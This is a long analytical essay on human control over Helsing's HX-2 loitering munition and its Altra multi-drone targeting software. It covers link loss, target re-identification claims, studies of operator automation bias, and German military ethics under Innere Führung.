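The operator now makes the most important decision, which in Köhler's account is to confirm that the object the drone has located is the one to attack. The commander of the Pokrovsk crew, call sign Black, gave DW a similar account, saying that the pilot confirms a target the AI has selected. He added that the HX-2 cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so the pilot has to judge that as well.

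After that the software flies the attack, and the operator can at most watch. Köhler said that whether the drone hits depends on the last three seconds, when it is diving at high speed towards a target that may be moving, through winds that differ from those higher up. It must correct for all of this within milliseconds, which no human pilot could do over a bad radio link.

The sequence puts the human decision near the target, where the link is least reliable. These radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, while the ground curves away. Over flat land, with a ten-metre antenna and no relay, a drone 80 kilometres away loses contact below about 260 metres. If it dives at 45 degrees and 220 km/h, it hits about six seconds later. On a long-range attack, the operator should therefore expect to lose the picture just before impact, even if the enemy does nothing.

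### Conflicting accounts of the operator's role

The German defence news site hartpunkt has published two descriptions of the operator's role that seem to contradict each other. In July 2025 its reporter Waldemar Geiger wrote that Helsing could technically let the AI decide to attack but, for ethical reasons, leaves that decision to humans, as Western armed forces also demand. Calibre Defence republished that report in English, with the phrase "human-in-the-loop". In UAS Vision's version, the later hartpunkt report on Köhler's briefing describes the HX-2 as a precision weapon "with an operator on the loop" and adds that such drones can complete missions "even without human input".

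The later report resolves most of the contradiction a few lines further on, where it includes the operator's confirmation among the steps of an attack. A drone that waits for confirmation has a human in the loop, regardless of what the mode is called. "Without human input" probably means that nobody has to steer the drone. "On the loop" may refer to another mode that needs no approval. But the phrase is a journalist's paraphrase in translation, and no quotation from Köhler supports it, so it is weak evidence that such a mode exists.

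Other trade reports are no better as evidence. Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) says a human stays "in the loop for all strike decisions", which is stricter than Helsing's own "in or on the loop". The writer may have had better information than the product page, or may just have simplified the wording.

The accounts of automatic target recognition conflict more seriously. On 9 July 2025 Brünjes told journalists that Ukraine would not use this function, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens, according to Fiorenza in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. A year later DW quoted Black as saying that the HX-2 can identify targets independently. Ukraine may have changed its mind, or Helsing may have improved the software enough to switch the function on. Brünjes may also have meant only that the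 drone would need human approval before attacking a target it had recognised, which would fit his other remarks that week.

The software may also have differed between batches. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the HX-2s in front-line tests lacked some of the planned AI components, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw*. Helsing (2026) disputed Bloomberg's claim that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and said the drone had been approved for front-line use. Helsing advertises software updates by radio, so an accurate description of the operator's role can become outdated without any visible change to the drone.

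### If the link holds until impact

If the link works throughout, the operator sees the target, approves the attack and watches the dive, so the human is in the loop. The operator is also on the loop if he or she can call off the attack after approving it. Neither Köhler's account nor the Ukrainian crew's mentions an abort command, but it would be surprising if there were none, since the drone can still receive commands from its operator.

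Even with such a command, supervision ends slightly before impact. At 220 km/h the drone covers about 61 metres a second, or roughly 180 metres in Köhler's last three seconds. An operator needs about a second to notice a change and react, and the video and the command both take time to travel. If a child runs out from behind the vehicle in the last two seconds, the operator will be too late to save her. The same is true of a drone that a pilot steers by hand.

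Before the dive, though, an operator with a working link has an advantage over someone firing a gun, because the HX-2 can stay in the area while the operator looks again. If the tank has moved, the drone can follow it, and if civilians have arrived, the operator can wait. If the crew have climbed out with their hands up, the law of war protects them, and the operator has some chance of noticing them on the video. The operator can still make mistakes, and a screen that has already marked the vehicle as a target makes them more likely.

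### If the link fails after approval

Helsing openly says that the HX-2 completes an attack if the link fails after approval. Ukrinform reported in July 2025 that the drone can continue through jamming once the operator has identified the target, locked on to it and authorised the strike, and that Ukrainian forces were already using this function. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a similar account in a video that DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* summarises, saying the drone can hit even a moving target after losing the link completely.

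A human approves the strike but can no longer supervise or stop it once the link to the drone is lost. How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies without the link.

| Distance to the target when the link fails | Time to impact at 220 km/h | Time to impact at 85 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 164 seconds | about 7 minutes |
| 2 km | 33 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 500 m | 8 seconds | 21 seconds |

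If the HX-2 loses its link 10 kilometres from the target, nobody can cancel the attack for the remaining 164 seconds of flight at top speed. That time could be much longer, because Calibre Defence gives 220 km/h as the maximum speed for the final approach. If the drone covers most of the distance at cruising speed, the attack cannot be cancelled for nearly seven minutes.

The situation at the target can change in that time. A lorry driving at 30 km/h travels 1.4 kilometres in 164 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in seven minutes. Someone walking to the target from 200 metres away arrives before the drone in either case. A crew needs only seconds to leave its vehicle and surrender.

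But the 10-kilometre case is probably rare if the operator approves the target using the drone's own video. A small camera is unlikely to show a vehicle clearly enough at that distance, so the operator will normally give approval when the drone is much closer, and the gap will last seconds or perhaps a minute or two. A long gap is more likely if someone approved the target earlier, from another sensor's images.

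During the gap, the software can follow a moving target as long as the camera keeps it in view. Civilians are a harder problem, because Helsing's managers and the Ukrainian crews describe software that recognises a vehicle and tracks it, but none of them mentions a function that detects people nearby and breaks off the attack. A surrender is harder still, because software that cannot tell a wreck from a working vehicle is unlikely to recognise that a crew has given up.

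Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An HX-2 operator whose screen has gone black doesn't break this rule, because nothing can become apparent to them. That is a weak defence for the people who decided that the drone should continue with nobody watching. The Bundestag's lawyers reached a similar view of weapons that lose their link to the operator.

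Helsing could limit the problem by making each approval expire. If the drone had to break off 30 seconds after losing contact, it could fly alone for about 700 metres at cruising speed, or 1.8 kilometres at top speed. The enemy would benefit from such a limit, but only a little if it were secret or varied.

Köhler's plans suggest that a single approval may come to cover a longer period. At present, he said, the HX-2 misses if the crew of a moving vehicle notices it and hides behind smoke grenades. In future the drone might recognise the smoke, pull away and attack again once the smoke clears, UAS Vision reported. This would make the drone more effective, and perhaps safer than letting it dive blindly into the smoke. But if the link is down, the drone would make its second attack under the first approval, after a pause in which the target was hidden from both the operator and the drone's camera.

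### If the link fails before anyone has seen the target on the drone's video

The hardest case arises when the HX-2 loses contact on its way to the target area. The operator has launched it at a reported target but hasn't yet seen that target through the drone's camera.

Brünjes told Ukrinform that in Ukraine, a drone that loses contact flies back to the last point where it had a connection. There the operator can reassess the situation, change the mission or pick a new target. This setting keeps the human in the loop but has a military disadvantage. An enemy that can jam a wide enough belt around its artillery can keep turning the drones back, and their battery life is limited.

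When the Ukrainian reporter asked whether the drone could instead find and strike the target by itself, Brünjes answered "Technically, yes". He said Helsing was not providing this function to Ukrainian forces "at this time" because they were operating on Ukrainian territory and the company wanted to keep the system under human control. If a customer did use the function, and the drone chose a vehicle from only coordinates and a description, the human would be neither in the loop nor on it. A tractor might be standing where the tank had been, or the original report might have been wrong, and nobody would check the target again before the strike.

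Helsing's advertising implies that the HX-2 has this ability, and in December 2024 Janes understood the company to mean that a drone with a broken link could still search for, identify and engage targets. Brünjes's answer is consistent with both the advertising and the drone's use in Ukraine, because the function exists but Helsing withholds it there. It is unclear whether the function is missing from Ukraine's drones or switched off.

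His reason is also narrower than it sounds. If Helsing holds back because the fighting is on Ukrainian soil, the same argument would apply to a German brigade defending Lithuania. It would not obviously apply to an attack on Russian territory, although the law protects Russian civilians just as much. By saying "at this time", Brünjes also left room for Helsing to change the limit if jamming gets worse. His answer is still one of the most useful public statements by anyone at Helsing, because he admitted that the limit is a choice.

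The Kenya exercise shows why it can be unclear whether a person approved an attack. A commander had seen live images of a particular vehicle and decided to attack it before the drone took off. If the drone had then lost its link and hit that vehicle, the human would have been in the loop, because a person had approved that attack, even though nobody had checked the drone's video. But if it had hit a different vehicle, nobody would have approved that attack.

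ARX Robotics calls the British system "man-in-the-loop", but lists "Autonomie für Flug und Zielbestätigung" (autonomy for flight and target confirmation) among the drone's contributions. In Köhler's account, the operator confirms the target. ARX did not build the HX-2 and may have used "confirmation" loosely. Read literally, the list describes a system in which the human decides at the command post and the drone confirms that it has found the right vehicle. Armies will find this attractive because it moves the human decision away from the place where the radio fails. It also makes human control depend on how well the software re-identifies targets.

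### The 99.9 per cent claim

Helsing says the HX-2 can find the same target again with 99.9 per cent accuracy, Ukrinform reported after the company's media day in July 2025. The software compares the time, direction of movement, coordinates and descriptive features of the object. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua repeated the figure in May 2026 but applied it to the drone's ability to stay locked on to an object.

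Re-identifying a target is harder than keeping hold of it. To keep hold of a target, the software compares each image with one from a fraction of a second earlier, when the tank was in almost the same place. To re-identify a target, it has to determine whether a tank it detects now is the one it detected some minutes ago, perhaps from another angle, in different light and with a second tank beside it. A figure of 99.9 per cent would be impressive for keeping hold of a target and astonishing for re-identification in combat.

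The figure is a company claim, and neither report explains how Helsing measured it. In a useful test, testers would designate a target, hide it from the drone for a known length of time and then let the drone search among similar vehicles. In some runs the target should be absent, as if it had driven into a barn, and the drone should then attack nothing. Testers would have to count missed targets separately from wrong ones, because missing a target wastes a mission, whereas accepting the wrong vehicle may kill people whom nobody chose to attack. If many of the runs are easy, overall accuracy can be high even when the drone sometimes accepts the wrong vehicle.

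The strength of the claim also depends on what the 99.9 per cent measures. If the software wrongly accepts one in every thousand other vehicles as its target, a drone that examines 200 vehicles on a busy road has an 18 per cent chance of accepting at least one wrong vehicle (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18), assuming the errors are independent. If Helsing means that 999 of every 1,000 complete searches end at the right vehicle, the claim is far stronger.

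Testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Köhler said that calibrating the drone to hit accurately under varied conditions takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, and that doing these in the field would take years, which is why Helsing relies heavily on simulation. The 99.9 per cent figure may well come from simulation or recorded video too. That would be a sensible way to develop the software, but weaker evidence of how it performs in a muddy field in November with the tanks under camouflage nets.

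Published trials do not show how often the HX-2 would attack the wrong target. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, it scored 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights, with its software tracking targets under jamming, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. But a hit does not show that the drone chose the right vehicle. Even if it had to re-identify its target on every flight and never chose wrongly, 17 flights would be compatible with an error rate of up to 16 per cent. The Bundeswehr's live-fire tests of November 2026 covered only the final part of an attack, from the approach to the effect of the warhead, as UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* reports.

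Even a perfect score would show only that the drone attacks the vehicle a person chose, not that attacking it is still right.

### The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles

The obvious defence of the HX-2 is that soldiers have used similar weapons for decades. A soldier with an American Javelin anti-tank missile aims at a tank, waits for the missile's infrared seeker to lock on, fires and takes cover. The missile then steers itself, and nobody can call it back. Few people regard this "fire-and-forget" missile as a killer robot. According to Calibre Defence, the HX-2's body also follows typical guided-missile design, though it has larger wings and uses propellers instead of a rocket motor.

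The comparison with the Javelin works well if the operator approves a target on the drone's video and the camera then keeps that target in view until impact. In both cases, a person selects one object and the weapon tracks it. The drone may even allow more control, because its operator can watch and think until the link fails, while the Javelin gunner can't influence the missile after launch. Someone who objects to the HX-2 in this situation but accepts the Javelin should explain why.

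One possible difference between the HX-2 and a Javelin missile is how long each flies after a human approves the strike. A Javelin reaches its target in well under half a minute, so the scene rarely changes much. An HX-2 that loses its link several kilometres out may fly on for minutes. This is a difference of degree, and limiting how long an approval lasts would largely remove it.

Re-identification is a bigger difference. The gunner fixes the missile's target before launch, and if the seeker loses the tank, the missile normally misses. When a drone loses its target and searches for it again, its software has to determine in flight which vehicle is the tank the operator approved. If the software is wrong, the drone attacks a target that no person has chosen.

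Some missiles also pick out their targets after launch. Anti-ship missiles such as the American Harpoon fly to an area and switch on their radar to look for a ship. The original British Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles in the same way. These are better precedents for the HX-2, and Helsing's defenders could fairly say that the law has not banned them. But armed forces have used them cautiously near civilians. The Royal Air Force could not use the original Brimstone in Afghanistan because its rules of engagement required a man in the loop, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker that let the crew mark the target. The Bundestag's lawyers mentioned the high seas as a place where an attack without a link might be lawful, presumably because there are fewer bystanders at sea.

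The HX-2, a slow electric drone, can also turn back, whereas a Javelin missile that has lost its tank comes down within seconds. According to Brünjes, the drone turns back in Ukraine if it loses contact before the operator has approved a target. An army that has its drones fly on and search for a target instead is making a choice that the technology does not require.

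## The Altra targeting software: one operator and many drones

The operator of a single HX-2 watches one video and judges one target. Helsing also sells Altra, software that lets one person direct several HX-2s at once. Before that person approves an attack, Altra has searched the reconnaissance data, picked out possible targets and suggested a weapon for each.

### What Altra does

According to Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, Altra combines live data from reconnaissance drones, human spotters and other sources into a single picture of the targets, which soldiers see on ground stations and handheld devices. Barone (2026) writes in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* that Altra recognises targets automatically and recommends attacks. It also matches targets to "effectors", the industry's word for anything that strikes, such as a howitzer, a mortar or a drone. When artillery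 fires, Altra corrects the aim.

The suggested weapon matters almost as much as the suggested target. An HX-2 carries about four kilograms of payload, while a 155-millimetre artillery shell weighs more than 40 kilograms and may land some way from the aiming point. An operator who approves the howitzer for a target near houses therefore accepts a greater danger to the people inside than with an HX-2.

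Helsing advertises Altra for "time-on-target" attacks, in which several weapons hit at the same moment, and for saturation attacks, which send more weapons than the defenders can stop. In both kinds of attack, the operator has to make several decisions close together in time.

On the Altra page, Helsing says operators "coordinate and adapt" these attacks but mentions no step at which anyone approves a strike. Its representatives were clearer in February 2026 at Enforce Tac, a security trade fair in Nuremberg, where they said that human operators keep the authority to attack. They were showing a simulator, linked to Altra, in which operators practise under jamming and in bad visibility and learn the system's limits. Barone reported that operators can switch between several autonomy modes, from highly assisted to more manual. Helsing has not publicly explained which modes require approval for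 each target.

### The partnership with Systematic

In September 2025, Helsing signed a partnership with the Danish company Systematic at the DSEI arms fair in London. More than 50 nations use Systematic's command software, SitaWare. According to Helsing's *Europe’s tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025), staff officers use SitaWare to draw up target lists, write orders, assign weapons and keep aircraft out of each other's way. An army that already has SitaWare could therefore add Helsing's drones without replacing its command system.

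*DSEI 2025*, a report for Janes by Rozouvan (2025), describes how a joint mission would work. Altra generates a plan for the swarm, and soldiers prepare and launch the drones. Onboard software analyses sensor data during the flight, and SitaWare passes the results up the chain of command. An operator at the ground station can upload a mission, take control of a drone or designate a target.

An operator can still step in and handle one drone directly. But the link to SitaWare makes it easier for an officer at headquarters to approve a target they know only as a symbol on a map. How an army connects the two companies' products would determine whether that officer sees the drone's video and how old the video is.

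Systematic also promises human control. In *Systematic and Helsing to make drones an integral part*, its business development director, Kartheeban Nagenthiraja, says that AI helps recognise patterns and analyse images, but that a human being is behind the decision to act. In the same article, Østergaard explains that an operator could activate a whole swarm from the command screen to identify an intruding drone and, if necessary, neutralise it. The operator does decide to activate the swarm, but if that is the only decision, the operator has not approved the attack on the particular drone that the swarm hits, and is not in the loop.

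### Claims about speed

Scherf told Janes that the partnership's main aim is "less operators and more drones". Rozouvan reported that Helsing's product director, Maxwell Adams, said the combined system would make missions about ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews the images afterwards. That baseline is weak, since the Ukrainian crews who fly the HX-2 already watch its video live. Helsing also describes Altra as a "10x force multiplier", which Barone considers difficult to verify from public information.

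Howe (2025) reports in *DSEI UK 2025* that a Systematic spokesperson said the company's software can deliver a decision within three to six seconds, depending on the user. This could mean that the software takes a few seconds to produce a recommendation, which would be harmless, or that a person takes only a few seconds to accept one.

The British Army is the best-known military user of Altra, through Project ASGARD, which is meant to help it find and strike targets faster and at longer range. The Ministry of Defence announced ASGARD in October 2024, awarded contracts in January 2025 and four months later had a prototype in Estonia for NATO's Exercise Hedgehog. The prototype included Altra and the HX-2. Scherf said in Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025) that Helsing and Systematic were already working together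 in ASGARD. The ministry wants a digital targeting network across the armed forces by 2027.

According to Prus's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*, General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said ASGARD "exponentially reduces the time to see, decide, and strike" and helps to double the army's lethality. Walker's statement doesn't include times in minutes or seconds, before or after the change. It also groups seeing, deciding and striking together, although only deciding concerns human control. If ASGARD saves an hour because headquarters no longer pass coordinates to each other by voice, nobody loses time to think. Cutting two minutes that an officer used to spend studying the picture saves much less time but may reduce human control more.

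### Ten seconds a target

Suppose Altra has assigned six HX-2s to six vehicles, and all the drones reach them within one minute. If one operator has to approve every attack from the drone's own video, the operator has ten seconds per target. In that time the operator has to find the right video, recognise the vehicle, check that it isn't already a wreck, look for civilians nearby and press a button. If the operator spends thirty seconds on a lorry that may belong to a farmer, six seconds remain for each of the other five targets.

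Simultaneous strikes make this harder because the operator must finish all six decisions before any drone hits. By the moment of impact, the first vehicle has gone unwatched for about fifty seconds, long enough for someone on foot to cover seventy metres. Yet by Systematic's figure of three to six seconds per decision, all six would take only 18 to 36 seconds, less than the schedule allows.

The operator also doesn't know which of the six vehicles to spend the extra time on. If the software were right about 95 per cent of the vehicles it lists (a hypothetical figure) and its errors were independent, about a quarter of groups of six would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). An operator checking a group would therefore usually have no mistake to find.

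An army can give the operator more time. It can stagger the drones' arrivals, since the HX-2 can wait over an area, but waiting drains the battery and gives the enemy a chance to shoot the drone down. It can add a second operator, but that gives up part of the saving that Helsing advertises. Or the operator can approve targets earlier, from reconnaissance images, but then more time passes between approval and strike. Jamming may force the operator to approve targets early by cutting off some of the drones before the operator gets to them.

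### What is missing from the screen

More time would not help with targets and bystanders that the operator never sees. Software that reduces hours of video to a short list has to leave most things out, and an operator is better off looking at six objects than at 200. But this selection, like the recognition threshold, is already part of the targeting decision.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which the operator can at least see the targets that the machine did not prefer. In a "triage trap", the software never shows the alternatives, so even a perfectly sceptical operator can only approve or reject what appears. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, saw something similar in a training exercise. Although nothing had malfunctioned, software monitoring a hotel's cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with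 his head down, in a simple disguise, and it ranked that camera's pictures below others. An analyst found him only by rewinding the video and noticing his uneven walk. This is a single anecdote about surveillance, but a similar failure is easy to imagine in software that looks for tanks.

The missing alternatives matter because Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between several military targets of similar value to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If two fuel lorries supply the same artillery battery, one parked in a village and one on an open road, and the software lists only the one in the village because its image is sharper, the operator cannot make the choice that the law requires. A picture showing only targets would also leave out the civilians whom the operator is supposed to protect. Altra's operators may well be able to open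 the full video or call up the rejected objects, but Helsing does not mention this.

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system shows how much can depend on settings that the operator doesn't control. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. It attributes the results instead to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If this is right, a rule about how long operators must look at each target would not have addressed the main problem.

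Talbert wants armies to require that their software show alternatives and uncertainty, even if that makes it slower. He also proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who approves it, that the screen should hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and that whoever authorises a strike should give the reason in one sentence. These proposals are sensible for a planned attack on a bridge. But in the example with six drones, saying the sentence aloud would take about half of the ten seconds, and Talbert concedes that some of his safeguards would be impractical when defenders have only seconds.

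### Experiments on automation bias

Recent experiments suggest that soldiers defer to machines less than critics fear. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 236 cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point and 702 young civilians from nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

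The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but it counts everyone who didn't switch as having rejected the advice. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as all the easy rounds with an algorithm (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so they seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 45 per cent figure may therefore overstate distrust of algorithms, and the figures for wrong advice are more informative.

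These results may still be too reassuring for Altra. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas Altra's operator starts from a recommendation. A system worth buying would also be right much more than half the time, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also could not measure what happens when the machine fails to point something out, which is the danger of relying on a list.

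*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting software by testing a purpose-built replica of a military system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer in Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, but more detailed information removed the difference (Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). This is good evidence that soldiers do not trust a machine merely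 because it is a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they would notice a wrong target, since a suspicious officer can also approve a mistake.

A smaller Australian experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested the effect of wrong on-screen labels. In the experiment, 81 officer trainees controlled a simulated gun that protected a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Whether the labels were correct, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to the decisions. But the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees had only one scene to watch and could look at the object themselves. Someone with a minute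 to check six videos has less chance to examine each object. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), however, concluded in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that people trusted a robot's advice too much. Participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. The findings may differ because of how well people could see for themselves.

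Unlike these experiments, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) had each participant watch several drones at once, in a simple task. The 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished, and they had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but increases of eight or more tended to lower it. Earlier research that the study cites suggests there is no universal limit to how many robots one person can supervise, because it depends on the task. Noticing a missing drone is much easier than judging a target, so the result cannot show whether six HX-2s are too many for one operator. It does suggest that an operator may do worse just after a second group of drones arrives.

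How far software narrows the options also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. Those with a single action chose faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible after a crash. There was no significant difference between two, four and six actions. Participants could always refuse every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. They were civilians and nobody could die, but the single-action condition resembles a screen that shows one target and one button. Showing an Altra operator even two real alternatives might help them feel that the decision is their own.

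### Does better information improve judgement?

Helsing argues that Altra should search for targets so that people can concentrate on judging them. Scherf made part of this argument when he said that soldiers no longer have to examine images frame by frame, and the company says Altra reduces the operator's workload. The argument is a serious one, because artillery crews have long fired at coordinates without seeing who was there, and a second drone may show a bus that a barn hides from the first. People also make terrible mistakes when automation bias plays no part. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

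The argument depends on what an army does with the time it saves. If Altra saves an operator five minutes of searching, the operator could use them to look more closely at the target or to attack more targets. "Less operators and more drones" suggests the second. Shereshevsky considers the increase in attacks a deeper risk than automation bias. Armies are allowed to attack lawful targets but do not have to, and they often leave many alone, partly because they cannot attack them all. In his illustration, human analysts might find a hundred targets in a year and an AI system fifty in a day, so destruction could grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. He presents this as theory, not as an experimental finding, and a brigade facing an invasion might reply that it needs to hit more tanks sooner. But on his theory, Altra could improve each decision and still lead to more civilian deaths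 overall.

To support its argument, Helsing would have to show that operators make better decisions with Altra than without it. Crews could work through the same recorded scenes with and without the software, some with one drone and some with six, and the testers would know what every object is. The software's list should sometimes include a civilian vehicle and sometimes omit the better target. If crews with Altra and six drones approved fewer wrong targets than crews with one drone and no recommendations, that would strongly support Helsing's argument. A gain in speed alone would not support it. Helsing's simulator already reproduces jamming and poor visibility and has tools for reviewing each session, so the company has most of what it needs for this comparison.

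## Innere Führung in two industry projects: GhostPlay and the Future Combat Air System

Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr's leadership philosophy, expects soldiers to understand an attack and take responsibility for it, so hitting fewer wrong targets would not be enough to satisfy it. Two projects have tried to build that expectation into weapons software. The Bundeswehr funds GhostPlay, which develops AI for fast tactical decisions. The Bavarian firm 21strategies took part in the project. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a plan by Germany, France and Spain for a crewed fighter jet that flies with drones. Airbus and the research organisation Fraunhofer set up a panel to consider its ethics.

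### Baudissin's argument

Wolf Graf von Baudissin, the best known of the reformers who developed Innere Führung, argued that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons become, the better the people behind them must know what they are doing. He warned that without moral commitment, a soldier could become a mere "functionary of violence". In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI-Based Defense Systems* (2021), Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at the Fraunhofer institute FKIE near Bonn, quotes both remarks from a 1969 book by Baudissin.

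Baudissin thought soldiers would need more character as machines did more of the fighting. He concluded that armies should do everything they can to put people in situations that challenge their responsibility and let them experience "die Folgen von Tun und Unterlassen" (the consequences of acting and of failing to act). Koch, in *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the closing chapter of an anthology from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, writes that the contributors quoted hardly anything else from the Bundeswehr's founding texts as often as this passage. The Catholic military bishop Franz-Josef Overbeck made a very similar point to the FCAS panel in October 2020. According to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), he feared that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system.

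In 1957 Baudissin expected automation to free human intelligence for work that suits human beings, and today's drone makers say much the same about software that searches images for tanks. But in the same decade he warned against an uncontrolled pleasure in things that function. Manufacturers and their critics can therefore both quote him, so a document that cites him is little evidence of how much the weapon does on its own.

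His demand that soldiers experience the consequences is more specific, and strike drones meet it poorly. The operator of an HX-2 may lose the video feed seconds before impact and never see who was standing there. An army could partly make up for this at little cost by having a second drone film the strike and requiring the operator to watch the recording.

In *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a chapter of the same anthology, Markus Grübel, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag, and Sonja Müller make human control the main criterion for whether a weapon fits the Bundeswehr's ethics. They borrow their definition of control from iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons. A person controls a system if he or she understands the situation well enough and, at the same time, can intervene.

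They admit that this does not settle every case, and give the American strike drone Switchblade as an example. By their description, people set its area and target in advance and can intervene during the attack, but the drone identifies and attacks the target by itself. An HX-2 that loses its data link is an easier case. It fails the test from that moment because nobody can intervene any more, however well the operator understood the scene before.

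Grübel and Müller also see a difficulty that engineers cannot remove. A soldier who believes the machine is wrong knows they may be wrong too, and still needs the confidence to overrule it. Grübel and Müller want the Bundeswehr to train this in its ethics classes, which military chaplains mostly teach. The training would have to include cases where the machine is right, since a soldier who overrules it every time isn't exercising judgement either.

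### What ten officers wanted

Yvonne Hofstetter and Joseph Verbovszky began with interviews about Innere Führung and AI that GhostPlay researchers held with ten Bundeswehr officers in 2022. By the study's own account, the sample is not representative. Hofstetter founded 21strategies, helps run it, and was GhostPlay's "value lead", the person in charge of its ethical analysis. Verbovszky worked at the Defense AI Observatory of the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, which is part of GhostPlay. Both were therefore describing a method that their own project used.

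The interviewers' guiding question was also leading. It asked the officers to help create a "morally good Smart Comrade" that the Bundeswehr would be glad to use and that would establish technology leadership. All ten supported the use of AI, but this is weak evidence of what officers in general think, because anyone who rejected such weapons would have had to reject the question first. The conditions the officers attached are more interesting, because the question didn't ask for any.

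The officers wanted to know the AI thoroughly before taking it into combat, and one asked for "really good training, and very realistic training". They also wanted quality assurance and standards. One officer asked how often the AI must reach a given result in a given scenario, and with what probability of error. The officers wanted to be free to refuse to use the AI. One said a military leader should decide personally whether to use it, without being ordered to.

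Helsing's claim that the HX-2 finds a target again with 99.9 per cent accuracy would not meet the second of these conditions, because Helsing has not publicly explained which scenario the figure refers to. The third would be hard to reconcile with how armies buy weapons. If a brigade receives strike drones in place of some of its artillery, a company commander who distrusts the software may have no other weapon to use.

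The officers agreed that responsibility lies only with the military leader who uses the AI. One said that nobody could pass it back to a developer who had programmed the system five years earlier. He compared AI to guided missiles, which he could neither see nor steer after launch. If one hit a civilian jet, he would have to answer for it, "and rightly so".

This position is honourable and suits manufacturers very well, but it is incomplete. A commander can fairly be held responsible for choosing the wrong area or ignoring a warning, but hardly for a recognition threshold that an engineer set too low and that no manual mentions. The officers seem to have sensed this, because they were willing to accept responsibility only on condition of training and tested quality. If those conditions aren't met, at least part of the responsibility should fall on the people who built or approved the system.

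Some of the officers' reasons had nothing to do with accuracy. One granted that an AI's decision might lead to fewer deaths on his own side, but said the relatives of the dead would then have nobody to talk to about it. He thought this might be worse than consequences that people can work through afterwards. Many readers will disagree, since the surviving comrades would presumably prefer the better decision. But he had identified a real part of responsibility, which is that a person can explain a decision and apologise for it.

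The officers agreed much less about what Innere Führung is. In the German original, Hofstetter notes that answers in such interviews often converge on the same terms after ten or twelve people, but these did not. The values the officers named ranged from a love of adventure to restraint. A general suggested that some people would call it ethical "when we win and they lose". An engineer who wants to build Innere Führung into a weapon therefore first has to choose between differing accounts of it.

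### Is the delay only a psychological problem?

Hofstetter and Verbovszky suggest that autonomous weapons make people uneasy because the effect comes later than the commander's decision and in a different place, so the machine appears to have made the decision. They also say that people generally prefer effects that follow soon after a decision. They therefore consider the unease psychological and say the commander needs willpower to bear it until the weapon takes effect.

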